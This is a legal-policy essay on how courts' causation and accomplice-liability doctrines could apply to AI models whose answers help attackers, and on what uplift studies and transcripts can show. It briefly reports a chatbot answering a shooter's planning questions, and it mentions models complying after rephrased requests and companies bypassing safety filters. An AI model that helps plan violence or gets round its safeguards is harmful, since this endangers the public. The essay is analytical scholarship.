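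The older cases support this conclusion unevenly. Each fire was enough to destroy the house, and each hunter had an even chance of having fired the shot. By contrast, a donor of $1,000 supplied a three-hundredth of the budget, which is not enough for an attack and probably not necessary for one. The boy with the erasers is the closest match to the donor, but he looks more like an accomplice than a cause.

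Judge Rovner, joined in dissent by Judge Williams, objected that the majority had eliminated the causation requirement while claiming to relax it. Posner had defended the relaxed rule by saying that without it, victims would have a wrong and an injury but no remedy. Rovner replied that an earlier panel of the court had set out several ways to link the donations to the murder, and that the Boims had not tried any of them. That is a good answer to Posner, because the case for excusing a plaintiff from proof is much stronger after someone has tried to find the proof and failed.

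Other courts have been stricter. *Money is Fungible, Causation Shouldn't Be* (Glikman, 2018) contrasts *Boim* with the approach of the federal appeals court in New York, which required a direct link between a defendant's actions and the attack, and argues that the Seventh Circuit's approach better fits the statute's purpose. The Seventh Circuit itself later set a limit when it rejected a claim against Deutsche Bank by the mother of an American soldier killed by a roadside bomb in Iraq. She had sued the bank for helping Iranian banks evade sanctions. The court held that plaintiffs must show proximate cause, a flexible requirement that the link between act and injury not be too remote. It described *Boim* as an exception to but-for causation, comparable to cases in which several firms spill waste into the same groundwater. The court left open the bank's argument that more recent Supreme Court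 decisions had abolished the exception.

### Where the law asks what would have happened

One of the decisions the bank had in mind was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, bought a gram of heroin from Marcus Burrage in April 2010 and died the next morning. He had also taken oxycodone and two sedatives. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years for selling heroin if death "results from" its use. At trial, a toxicologist called the heroin a contributing factor, but neither the toxicologist nor a medical examiner could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The medical examiner thought his death would have been much less likely. The judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage got 20 years.

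All nine justices voted to reverse that part of the conviction. Justice Scalia's opinion gave "results from" its ordinary meaning, which requires that the death would not have happened but for the heroin. A but-for cause does not have to be the only cause or the main one. If someone poisons a man already weak from several diseases, the poison caused his death so long as he would otherwise have lived. Scalia also gave a baseball example, in which a 1–0 win results from the first batter's home run but a 5–2 win does not, though the home run helped.

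The government had proposed a looser test, under which the heroin only had to contribute to a combination of drugs that was itself a but-for cause of death. Scalia objected partly because this test set no minimum contribution. He asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50 percent more likely, or 15 percent, or five, and answered, "Who knows." He thought a criminal statute could not leave that to guesswork.

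The Court neither accepted nor rejected an exception for cases where several causes are each sufficient, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. Scalia gave the example of an attacker who fatally stabs a victim at the same moment that someone else, acting independently, shoots the victim in the head. The first attacker is generally guilty of homicide even though the victim would have died anyway.

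A but-for test also requires choosing what to imagine in place of the thing removed. The Court imagined Banka's last day without Burrage's heroin but with the other drugs he took, and did not consider whether he would have bought heroin from another dealer. If courts allowed for such substitutes, a dealer in a city with many dealers might never be the but-for cause of a death. In an uplift study, the researcher makes this choice openly by setting the baseline.

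### From relative risk to the probability of causation

Toxic-injury cases, in which a plaintiff blames a disease on a drug or chemical, have given courts the most experience in drawing conclusions about one person from results about a group. The evidence is often a study comparing people who were exposed with people who weren't. Many courts reason that if exposure more than doubles the risk of the disease, it more likely than not caused the plaintiff's case.

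The same arithmetic applies to an uplift study. Suppose 10 of every 100 people succeed at a task with web search alone, and 15 of every 100 succeed with web search and a model. If the model never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, then 10 of the 15 would have succeeded without it and 5 would not. The probability that the model was a but-for cause of success for a person picked at random from the 15 is therefore 5/15, or 33%.

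In general, if p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, the probability of causation is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. This equals (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk, p₁/p₀. A rise from 10% to 15% is a relative risk of 1.5 and gives a probability of 33%, as above. A rise from 10% to 25% is a relative risk of 2.5 and gives 60%. A relative risk of 2 gives exactly 50%, so only a relative risk above 2 meets the civil standard of "more likely than not."

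As relative risks, Scalia's figures of 50, 15 and 5 percent are 1.5, 1.15 and 1.05. They correspond to probabilities of causation of about 33%, 13% and 5%, so none would satisfy even a civil court that used this method. Criminal courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt. If proof beyond reasonable doubt meant 95% certainty, a prosecutor relying on a study alone would need a relative risk of 20.

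Judges disagree about how firmly to apply the doubling rule. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit required families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it more than doubled the risk. The New Jersey Supreme Court, in the asbestos case *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), treated a relative risk of 2 as one piece of evidence, not a condition for winning. The 2011 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies produced for judges, accepts that a relative risk of 2 implies a 50% likelihood that the exposure caused the disease, provided that the study is valid, the plaintiff resembles the people in it, and the exposure did not merely hasten a disease the plaintiff would have developed anyway. Evidence about the particular plaintiff can raise or lower that figure.

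### What Greenland and Robins objected to

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that the formula does not, in general, give the probability of causation. It counts only the number of cases in the exposed group beyond what the unexposed group would predict, but an exposure can also contribute to cases outside that excess.

The formula can understate the model's causal role in one way if the model changes who succeeds. Suppose the ten people who would have succeeded with web search all follow a wrong answer from the model and fail, while the model enables 15 others to succeed. The study would still record 10% against 15%, and the formula would still give 33%, even though the model was a but-for cause of all 15 successes. The study cannot distinguish this from the case where the model harmed nobody's chances, because no participant does the task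 both ways under identical conditions. The two success rates establish only that the model was a but-for cause of between 33% and 100% of the successes.

Timing is the other difficulty, and it was central to Greenland and Robins's argument. If a chemical gives someone cancer at 50 instead of 70, it has done serious harm, but a study that counts only how many people ever develop cancer will not record an extra case. Likewise, a model might let someone finish a task in March instead of December, and a study that records only whether they succeeded would miss that gain. Whether the model caused the attack then depends on whether we mean an attack in March or an attack at any time.

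The objection matters only when the relative risk is below 2. Because the formula gives a minimum probability that the model made the difference, a relative risk above 2 from a sound study still supports "more likely than not" for someone like the participants. A court that dismissed every case below 2 would be mistaking that minimum for the actual probability, since a result below 2 does not show that the model probably made no difference.

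The formula's result applies to someone like the study's participants, and it can differ greatly between groups. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 1% to 6% and experts' from 80% to 85%. The uplift is five percentage points for both groups, but the formula gives 83% for a novice who succeeded and about 6% for an expert who did. A study that mixed the two groups would produce an average that fitted neither, and a real attacker may have had more training, patience or help than any volunteer.

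Small samples make the result even less certain. With 100 people in each group, success rates of 10% and 25% give a relative risk of 2.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.3 to 4.9. That corresponds to a probability of causation between about 21% and 80%, so even this apparently large effect would leave the civil question unsettled. These figures also cover only success at the study's task. An attacker has to complete many other steps, and a court would need separate evidence that the attack depended on this one.

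### When several models are equally good

All these figures change with the baseline, as in the bicycle trial. The table uses invented numbers. In every case, 25% of people succeed with model A, and only the comparison group's tools differ.

| What the comparison group may use | Success rate without model A | Relative risk | Probability of causation by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet | 2% | 12.5 | 92% |
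| Web search without AI | 10% | 2.5 | 60% |
| Web search and a weaker AI model | 20% | 1.25 | 20% |
| Web search and an equally good AI model | 25% | 1 | 0% |

Against web search, model A would pass the doubling test, and against an equally good rival it appears to add nothing.

Suppose three companies offer equally good models, and each tests its own against the other two. All three can truthfully report no uplift, even though people with access to any of the models succeed 25% of the time, compared with 10% for people with web search alone. If one company withdrew its model, the success rate would stay at 25%, but if all three did, it would fall to 10%. Posner's hundred donors are in a similar position, since each could say that their $1,000 made little difference to the organization.

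Under the rule for two fires, neither person may escape liability by pointing to the other. Posner quoted the reason given in Prosser and Keeton's treatise on tort law, which is that such an excuse would protect every defendant in turn and leave the victim with nothing. But that rule was made for sufficient causes that all operated, as when both fires reached the house. An attacker who used model A may never have opened B or C, which makes them more like Bill's ladder. Another rule in the same treatise, based on whether the defendants' combined conduct was a but-for cause, fits better. In *Burrage*, however, Scalia noted that as of 1984 no court had approved that formulation, and the justices rejected the government's version of it for the drug statute.

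A court could reach the same result more simply by refusing to consider substitutes that nobody used, as the Court in effect did when it didn't consider whether Banka could have bought heroin from another dealer. It would then ask what the attacker could have done without model A and without switching to B or C. A study with web search as its baseline would come closer to answering that question than a study with a rival model as its baseline. The counterargument is that the attacker could have switched, so A's absence would have saved no one. That gives a single company a fair reason to doubt that withholding its model would reduce the danger, but it is a poor guide for a government deciding whether all the companies should add safeguards, because the government can change what all three offer at once.

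The same thing can happen over time. Suppose web search gives a 10% success rate, and each of five successive models raises the rate by a fifth, to 12%, 14.4%, 17.3%, 20.7% and 24.9%. Each model has a relative risk of 1.2 compared with its predecessor, so the probability of causation is about 17%, well below the threshold set by the doubling rule. But the fifth model has a relative risk of almost 2.5 compared with web search, which is above that threshold.

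## Must the help be aimed at a particular crime?

A study would report the same relative risk whether the model gave everyone an identical leaflet or worked through each person's plan with them. Courts care a good deal about that difference. A locksmith who teaches a class helps everyone who signs up, including any burglars. If one student stays behind and describes the back door of a house he means to rob, and the locksmith explains how to open it, that is directed help, meaning help fitted to a particular crime or wrongdoer.

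Directed help matters partly as evidence of intent. A locksmith has many innocent reasons to teach a class but hardly any to discuss the back door a burglar plans to open. Some courts go further and require directed help for liability, so a supplier who only served the public is not liable even if they knew about the crimes. The usual reason is to protect ordinary trade. Almost anyone who sells to the public knows that a few customers are criminals, and without some limit, shops and phone companies would have to investigate their customers or turn them away. Section 2339B is an exception because it requires no link to any planned crime.

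### Sugar and morphine

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Falcone* (1940) involved five dealers who sold sugar, yeast or cans, some of which ended up at illegal stills around Utica, New York. Prosecutors charged the dealers with joining the distillers' conspiracy and had some evidence that they knew what their customers were doing. One dealer had refused a distiller credit, saying, "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky."

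The Court ruled for the dealers. It held that a seller who knows the supplies are for illegal distilling does not join the distiller's conspiracy with others if the seller doesn't know the conspiracy exists. This does not mean that all knowing suppliers are innocent. Prosecutors had not charged the dealers with aiding the distilling itself, so the Court did not decide whether they had aided it.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conviction. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, sold morphine to John Tate, who distributed it illegally. Tate was a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Direct Sales was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine.

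The company had also pushed its sales by giving a 50 percent discount on narcotics and listing morphine in lots of up to 5,000 tablets, when many competitors listed no more than 100. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that convicted doctors were using it as a source. About 27 percent of the 204 doctors convicted were Direct Sales customers, although more than 1,350 wholesalers sold narcotics to doctors. The company dropped the 5,000-tablet listing but kept selling Tate 1,000 at a time, and stuck a red label on one letter to him suggesting that he anticipate his future needs and take advantage of the discounts.

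Any doctor could order the same tablets. The justices gave two reasons for treating them differently from sugar. A huge order for a restricted drug is much better evidence of the buyer's intentions than a huge order for sugar. And because advertising barely increases the lawful demand for morphine, a company that advertises it heavily is mostly creating illegal demand, which suggests that it wants the illegal sales. Even so, the Court said that a seller who knew of a buyer's illegal purpose but did nothing to encourage the purchases might not be a conspirator.

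A distiller needs sugar about as badly as an illegal morphine dealer needs morphine, so the usefulness of the goods does not explain why these cases came out differently.

### The answering service

The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria* (1967) tried to draw a rule from the two decisions. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service. He told the police that 9 or 10 of his customers were prostitutes and that he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution. The trial judge threw out the indictment and the appeals court agreed, because Lauria knew about the prostitution but there was too little evidence that he meant to further it.

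According to the court, intent is easiest to establish with direct evidence, for example that a supplier advised customers on how to use the goods illegally. Without such evidence, a court can infer intent if the supplier has a special interest in the crime. Signs of such an interest include charging criminals inflated prices, selling something with no honest use, such as marked cards, and selling far more than lawful demand could explain. Lauria had done none of these things.

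The court also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough if the crime is serious. One of its examples was a person who sells gasoline knowing that the buyer will use it to make firebombs. These remarks did not decide the case, since prostitution was only a misdemeanor, and the court declined to say whether knowledge would be enough for every felony. But they weaken any claim that *Lauria* always protects a supplier who treats all customers alike. For a weapon that could kill many people, the seriousness of the crime could replace tailoring as evidence of intent.

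### Guns and internet connections

In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a wholesaler over guns that traffickers had smuggled to its drug cartels. A 2005 federal law bars most suits against gun companies over other people's crimes, but makes an exception for a company that knowingly violated a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico relied on that exception, arguing that the makers had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns illegally.

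All nine justices ruled against Mexico in June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the 2005 law barred the suit because the complaint did not plausibly allege that the gun makers had aided and abetted dealers' unlawful sales to Mexican traffickers. The justices did not hold that a gun maker can never be an accomplice.

Justice Kagan's opinion accepted that such sales take place and that the makers know it. Howe reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* that Mexico failed partly because it did not identify particular crimes that the makers had assisted. Mexico had also said in its own complaint that the makers sold to rogue and law-abiding dealers on equal terms. It had pointed to the design of the guns, including military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish-language names, but Kagan replied that many lawful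 buyers like those guns too.

The federal appeals court in Boston, which had earlier sided with Mexico, imagined a more damning set of facts. A gun maker stands beside a dealer at the border and watches ten customers collect guns, eight of them well-known cartel agents. The maker then adjusts its advertising to appeal to the cartel, supplies more guns, and does this repeatedly. That would be directed help on almost any definition, and the appeals judges thought Mexico had alleged something fairly similar. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, whose author had signed a brief supporting Mexico, argues that the justices demanded a lot of detail for such an early stage. That criticism is fair, because plaintiffs often cannot learn which dealers a manufacturer knew about until a court orders the manufacturer to hand over its records.

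The U.S. Supreme Court made tailoring part of the rule itself in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections used to share copyrighted music illegally. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. But Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement it identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

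The Court reversed, holding that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to it. Inducement means active encouragement, such as marketing file-sharing software as a tool for piracy. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Internet access has many lawful uses, so it does not meet that test.

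Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority's rule too rigid. Under that rule, a company can sell a new connection without fear of liability to a man who says another provider cut him off after years of piracy. Sotomayor would have kept the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from very specific knowledge. Cox lacked such knowledge because it knew which household's connection had been used for piracy, but not who had used it.

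The decision concerns copyright, so it does not govern claims about weapons or violence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* predicts that the decision will also make it generally harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement.

### Backpage and FedEx

In 2018 the Justice Department seized Backpage, a classified advertising site known for prostitution ads, and indicted seven people who had created or managed it. The main charge required proof of specific intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. Two executives pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023 a jury convicted three more, but convicted one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, only of money laundering. By contrast, when FedEx went on trial for shipping drugs for illegal pharmacies, prosecutors dropped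 the charges within days.

Just Security's guide for practitioners compares the Backpage and FedEx cases and finds that three differences mattered, including how detailed the help was. Prosecutors alleged that Backpage staff edited ads to remove explicit offers of sex for money and then published them, and that they coached advertisers on rewording ads to pass the site's own moderation. FedEx allegedly kept carrying parcels after warnings from drug regulators and Congress, but it did not help the pharmacies evade the police.

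FedEx also gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, while Backpage's advice on disguising a prostitution ad was useful only to someone selling prostitution. Finally, Backpage had built much of its business around the crime, whereas online pharmacies made up only a small part of FedEx's business. Backpage tried to win the market for prostitution ads when its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section, and it used offshore contractors to create more of them.

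This comparison is useful, but the evidence for it is thin because the government did not say why it dropped the FedEx case. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies. That may have hurt the prosecution as much as anything about the service. UPS, which also offered a general delivery service, paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

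How useful the help was to the criminals again seems a poor guide. An online pharmacy can do little without a way to deliver its drugs, whereas an advertiser could perhaps have learned to reword an ad without help.

### Instructions, publishers and students

When the help consists of words, free speech law gives another reason to ask whom the speaker meant to help. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may not punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking unless the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A bomb manual would rarely meet that test, because its readers may wait months before acting.

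In 1996 Congress asked the Justice Department how far the law could restrict bomb-making information. The department's 1997 report found that such information was already easy to get from books and the internet. It concluded that the Constitution would still allow the government to punish someone who spreads the information intending that others use it for a crime, or who gives it to a particular person knowing that this person plans a crime. The department was more cautious about punishing people who publish to everyone and merely know that some unidentified reader will probably misuse the information, because such a law could reach publishers with legitimate purposes.

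Congress followed that distinction in 1999, when it enacted 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. One part of the law forbids teaching people how to make or use them, or distributing that information, with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence. This part can apply to a website open to everyone. Another part forbids teaching or giving the information to a person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime. The teacher need not want the crime to happen, so a man who explains a device to a stranger for a fee, knowing that the stranger plans to attack a courthouse with it, could be guilty even if he would rather the attack failed.

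The maximum sentence is 20 years. Neither part requires that the information be secret, that the student learn anything, or that anyone build a weapon, so a finding of no uplift would be no more of a defense here than under the material support statutes.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit considered how far *Brandenburg* protects a published manual. In 1993 James Perry, hired by Mildred Horn's former husband, murdered Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a guide to contract killing, from its publisher, Paladin, and followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

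To get a quick ruling on free speech, Paladin made the unusual choice to let the court assume that it had assisted Perry and had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire. The trial judge ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg*, but the appeals court reversed and let the suit go to trial. It reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of crime but not detailed instructions from someone who intends to help criminals commit it. The judges also thought a jury could infer that intent from the book and its marketing, since *Hit Man* had so little use except as a guide to murder. Paladin settled in 1999, before a jury could consider the question.

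*Hit Man* was aimed at a type of crime, but Paladin knew nothing of Perry or his victims. The decision shows that a publisher can face an accomplice claim without tailoring its help to a particular person, at least if it intends criminals to use that help. Because Paladin conceded this intent, the case is a weak guide to publishers who deny it, as nearly all would. Tone (2026), writing for the free speech group FIRE in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, notes that the ruling remains controversial among First Amendment advocates. Tone distinguishes generic bomb-making instructions from a guide, written for the Islamic State, to blowing up a specific building in Washington.

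### "Specific direction"

Judges on the international tribunals disagreed about whether the help must be aimed at a crime, apart from what the helper knew or wanted. Momčilo Perišić was chief of staff of the Yugoslav army while it supplied soldiers, weapons and other aid to the Bosnian Serb army, which besieged Sarajevo and carried out the massacre at Srebrenica. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced him to 27 years in prison for aiding and abetting such crimes. In February 2013 its appeals judges acquitted him.

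The judges in the Perišić case held that an aider's help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Perišić had aided the Bosnian Serb army, but that army was also fighting a war, which is not in itself a crime under the law the tribunal applied, and he was far from where soldiers committed the atrocities. The judges therefore wanted evidence that the aid was meant for the crimes and not just for the war. Two of them wrote separately that specific direction might fit better as part of the mental state, though they accepted that the tribunal's earlier decisions had treated it as part of the act.

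The requirement did not last long. In September 2013, the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to adopt it when they upheld Charles Taylor's convictions. In January 2014, in *Šainović and others*, a majority of a different panel of the Yugoslav tribunal's appeals judges rejected it and said *Perišić* had misstated the law. Both panels kept the older test of substantial effect and knowledge.

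A requirement of specific direction protects governments that arm an ally and later learn that some of its soldiers have committed war crimes. But it also protects an official who knows that an army is committing large-scale massacres and keeps sending it ammunition, as long as the ammunition is also useful in ordinary battles. The later judgments are more convincing on that point, because ammunition sent for general use can also be used to kill prisoners. They give less protection to suppliers of goods with many uses, who must rely on showing that they did not know about the crimes or that their help had little effect.

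### One model for everyone, one answer for each user

A chatbot company offers the same model to millions of people, but the model tailors each answer to what one person has typed. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) reports that on the day a young man killed two people at Florida State University in 2025, he asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at his school and when the student union was busiest. On its own, the question about the student union could come from anyone who wants to avoid a lunch queue.

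This is arguably a general service, because nobody at the company chose to help him. Its staff trained the model, set the price and wrote the rules before he typed anything, and they offered him what they offered everyone. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court took the same view of algorithms that automatically matched ISIS videos to likely sympathizers. Tone adds that a developer has much less reason to foresee an attack on a particular building than the publisher of a guide to bombing it, even if a user could get identical information from both. Tone also argues that developers can't be expected to know what each user will do when there are so many conversations every day. Sheppard, a criminal defense specialist, also thinks current law would not treat the company as an accomplice. Software cannot want a crime to succeed, and the developers could say, like Lauria, that they had no stake in it.

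The opposing argument starts from the fact that a chatbot writes its answers, whereas a recommendation algorithm selects from videos that other people made. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, point out that a model can generate harmful instructions that appear in none of the texts it learned from, so there may be no other author to blame. They oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability for AI companies, and want courts to look closely at how each system works.

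The company may also know far more than the suppliers in the older cases did. Cox had only a connection's address, but a chatbot company may have the user's plan in the user's own words, linked to an account. It is therefore closer to the shop in Sotomayor's example, where the customer describes his piracy before he buys. If a human employee read the plan and wrote the same reply, prosecutors would have the kind of direct evidence that the *Lauria* court called the simplest case. For a lesson in making explosives, they could also use the part of section 842(p) that covers known recipients. Lauria's defense, which Sheppard expects developers to raise, is weakest for murder because the court suggested that knowledge alone might be enough for serious crimes.

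All of this depends on whether anyone at the company knew of the plan. If no employee saw the conversation, it is hard to say that the company had the knowledge these laws require, even if the answer closely fitted the plan. The general-service argument is then the stronger one. It becomes much weaker once staff have read the conversation, understood the plan and left the account open. The effect of an automated warning that nobody reads is harder to predict, and a company that set up its system that way to avoid learning about crimes could be accused of willful blindness.

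Just Security's guide distinguishes companies that only create a model from companies that also run it for users. A company that releases a model for anyone to download usually sees no conversations, which makes it more like the yeast dealer. A company that hosts its own chatbot can monitor what people do with it. The guide still says either kind of company could be criminally liable only in narrow circumstances, and that prosecutors would probably look for deliberate choices, such as configuring a model to bypass its safety filters or teaching users to get around them.

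### What a transcript can show

An average uplift score leaves out nearly all of this evidence. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a task with web search alone, and 10% succeed. Another 1,000 attempt it with a model. Of these, 950 get only general explanations, and 95 of them succeed. The other 50 describe their exact circumstances, get answers tailored to those circumstances, and all succeed. The model group's success rate is 14.5%, so the uplift is 4.5 percentage points. A model that gave all 1,000 people the same mildly useful handout could produce the same figure.

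Transcripts would distinguish the two models by showing whether the user had revealed a plan before getting the answer and whether the answer used the plan's details. They would also show whether the model suggested a next step without being asked, suggested ways to avoid detection, or refused at first and then complied when the user rephrased the request. Advice on avoiding detection would matter especially, because the Backpage prosecutors emphasized the coaching so heavily.

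They would not prove that the fitted answers caused the 50 successes. The researcher assigned people to the model at random, but the participants chose whether to describe their circumstances. Those who did may have been more capable or determined to begin with, and some might have succeeded with web search instead. A model can also fit its answer to every detail of a plan and still get the chemistry wrong, in which case the transcript would look alarming even though the uplift could be zero.

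A transcript can also mislead about the user's intent. A user who describes a bombing may be writing a novel, or may be planning a bombing and using the novel as a cover story. A transcript is even weaker evidence of the company's intent. To establish that, a court would need the modern equivalents of the red label on Tate's letter, such as marketing plans, internal warnings, and records of which conversations the staff had read and what they did next.

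## Does teaching a skill count for more than giving information?

Teaching a burglar to pick a lock may help him more than giving him a diagram of it, which may be useless if he has never held a pick. Some laws reflect this difference. American sanctions and export controls exempt most published information but restrict services and assistance, and the UK has separate offenses for possessing terrorist instructions and for training terrorists. The material support statutes, however, cover both training and expert advice, with the same penalties.

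### "Training" and "expert advice"

For both material support offenses, the U.S. Code defines training as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge." A lesson in picking a particular kind of lock is therefore training, but a lecture on the history of locks probably isn't. The Code defines expert advice or assistance as help "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge." A locksmith who only tells a burglar which pick to buy hasn't taught a skill, but the tip can be expert advice because it draws on specialized knowledge.

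Congress added expert advice to the list in 2001. It added both definitions in 2004, after federal judges in California had found the word "training" too vague. The Ninth Circuit thought speakers still could not tell from the new definition of training whether a lesson in international law imparted a skill or general knowledge, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Humanitarian Law Project*.

*United States v. Farhane*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2011, involved more typical help. Tarik Shah, a martial arts instructor, offered to train al Qaeda fighters in hand-to-hand combat, and his friend Rafiq Sabir, a doctor, agreed to treat wounded ones. Their recruiter was an undercover FBI agent, so no fighter received training or treatment. Shah pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Sabir, and the appeals court upheld the conviction, rejecting his argument that the statute was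 too vague. Many gyms taught the skills Shah offered, but neither definition makes an exception for what people can learn elsewhere.

### Published information and private help

US export controls cover information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's regulations restrict the "technology" needed to develop, make or use certain products, whether it is in a blueprint or a conversation. An engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague may need a license. But the regulations exclude most published information, meaning what the public can freely get and pass on, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. They also exclude what universities teach in their ordinary courses.

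That exclusion does not cover every use of published information. The same regulations forbid Americans to support foreign chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programs without a license, and support includes any service they know may assist such a program. The State Department's rules on military equipment also exclude public information from controlled "technical data," but their definition of a "defense service" includes assisting and training foreigners and has no such exclusion. An engineer could email a foreign air force a public article on aircraft repair, but might need a license to coach its mechanics through the same article.

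Since 2020, the Commerce Department has also kept control of some files already posted online, namely those that a 3D printer or similar machine can turn directly into a gun. Such a file replaces much of the skill that someone would need to machine a gun from a drawing.

The prosecution of Virgil Griffith raised the question of whether explaining public information is a service. Griffith, an American, worked for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency network. In April 2019 he spoke at a conference in North Korea, although the State Department had refused him permission to travel there. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to provide services to North Korea in violation of sanctions. He asked the court to dismiss the charge, arguing that he had given about 100 listeners only basic information they could have found on Google.

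The trial judge in *United States of America v. Virgil Griffith*, Castel (2021), refused. He held that a service is useful labor or effort, paid or unpaid, and noted that lawyers, accountants and technology advisers often provide their services through words. Griffith also relied on an exemption for "informational materials," which the Treasury Department applies only to materials "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. An earlier appeals court had similarly distinguished widely circulated standardized materials from "bespoke" ones. On that view, mailing a textbook to Pyongyang would be exempt, but answering a reader's questions about how to apply it might not be.

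Prosecutors said they could prove that Griffith had drawn diagrams on a whiteboard and answered questions. Castel left it to a jury to decide whether this was exempt, and said the government would have to prove that the planned services went beyond "preexisting information." The alleged conspiracy lasted 15 months, so Griffith could be guilty even if the talk itself was exempt. Before the trip, he had texted a colleague that setting up an Ethereum node in North Korea would help the country get around sanctions.

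Griffith pleaded guilty, so no jury decided the question. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reports a sentence of 63 months and a $100,000 fine in *United States Citizen Who Conspired To Assist North Korea In Evading Sanctions*. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had also tried to recruit other Americans and to arrange a cryptocurrency exchange between North and South Korea. The case is therefore weak authority for the idea that a talk on public facts is a crime in itself. It does show that arguing the facts were public may not be enough to get a charge dismissed. Even that may change, because Castel deferred to the Treasury's reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

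The Treasury's rule would be awkward to apply to chatbots. A chatbot writes each answer after the user asks, so hardly anything it produces is "fully created and in existence" beforehand. Read literally, the rule would treat a reworded encyclopedia entry as custom-made. The appeals court's distinction is more useful, because a court could ask whether the answer added anything tailored to the user.

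### Manuals and trainers in UK law

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, under which the jury convicted Terence Brown, is mainly about information. In *R v K* (2008), the Court of Appeal limited it to documents likely to give "practical assistance" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The section therefore covers instructions for building a bomb but not a pamphlet that merely praises bombers.

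The House of Lords considered section 58 the following year in *Regina v G; Regina v J*. It held that the information must by its nature be designed to give practical assistance, but that prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendant had a terrorist purpose. One defendant, a prisoner with schizophrenia, said he had collected material on explosives to provoke the guards. Under *R v K*, almost any purpose other than helping terrorists could have been a reasonable excuse. The Law Lords rejected that reading and held that wanting to provoke the guards was not a reasonable excuse.

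Prosecutors can use section 58 against people who are not terrorists, because motive is not part of the offense. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three children at a dance class in Southport, was also convicted under section 58 of possessing an al Qaeda training manual, although the authorities did not class his attack as terrorism (Hall, 2026, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*).

Under section 6 of the Terrorism Act 2006, it is an offense to teach certain skills knowing that the student intends to use them for terrorism. A student with that intention also commits an offense by receiving the training. An older offense covers weapons training, but people whose purpose had nothing to do with terrorism have a defense. UK law is in one respect stricter about information than about skills, because someone can commit an offense by possessing a manual, even with no link to a terrorist plan.

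In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Jonathan Hall (2025), the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation until November 2026, considered how these offenses apply to chatbots. He suggested that a chatbot could save an attacker from downloading a manual, make complex instructions easier to follow, and give technical advice that would otherwise come from a specialist contact. He expected the gains to be "incremental rather than dramatic" and to matter most to people acting alone. Hall knew of only one case in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack, but GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has since pointed to a growing list of such cases.

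A human contact is also a risk to the attacker. LBC's *Top terror expert warns 'we can't underestimate' impact of AI on terrorism*, which reports an interview with Hall, notes that a would-be terrorist once had to meet someone and prove he was not an informant. A chatbot removes that obstacle, unless the company that runs it is watching the conversation. An uplift study would miss this benefit because its participants have no reason to fear informants.

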